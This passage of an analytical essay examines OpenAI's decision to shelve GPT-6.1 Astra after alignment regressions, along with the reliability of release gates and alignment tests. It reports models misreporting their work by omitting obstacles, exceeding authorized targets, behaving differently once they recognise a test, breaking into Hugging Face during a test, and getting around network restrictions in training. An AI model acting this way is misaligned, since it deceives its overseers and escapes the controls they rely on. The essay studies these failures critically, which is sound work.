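OpenAI has not published a threshold. In an OpenAI statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work, and that the bar for release is "extremely high". Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

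OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding work, and behaves well in realistic work environments. OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the reference model scores zero, any failure by a new model is a regression, so whether the new model passes the release check depends on how many failures the check allows.

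OpenAI evidently tolerates some regressions. It released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault resembles one of those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The regression may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged it less serious. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to both models.

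Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. That objection is stronger when the threshold is unpublished, because the company can relax it under commercial pressure without anyone noticing. In this case the pressure favored release, since OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away.

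#### Whether the tests can be trusted

The alignment tests evidently measured something that the capability scores did not, since the two moved in opposite directions. The 2025 A/B test was not independent of the reward in this way. The newer tests have a different weakness: a model may recognize them as tests and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, which is encouraging because a gate only needs to rank the candidate and the reference correctly. That ranking becomes less reliable if one of them recognizes tests more often than the other, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

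The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a release, but the promise may not have been the cause. The company had other reasons for caution by then. For example, its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

### Releases are not training steps

Both decisions determined which finished model the public would use, whereas the gate in an anchored loop determines how training continues. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 moved users to older weights, but the company did not say whether it also trained the next update from them. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the causes of the problems and use the model's base for further reinforcement learning, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Using the base could mean continuing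 from the rejected weights, as AlphaGo Zero's learner did, or restarting from an earlier stage.

Releases are also much rarer than training checkpoints. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and people weighed the evidence for each. A training loop may apply the same rule dozens of times without human judgement. Two release decisions are too few to estimate how often a given threshold would be wrong, though they can show how a gate fails or succeeds.

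OpenAI has since begun to put checks inside training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment from step to step and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It had already begun one such pause when it published this argument. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20 a research model in training got around its network restrictions through a configuration error, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, for 11 days. These checks come closer to controlling training itself than a release check does, but OpenAI has not described a numerical update threshold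 or a rule for restoring earlier weights.
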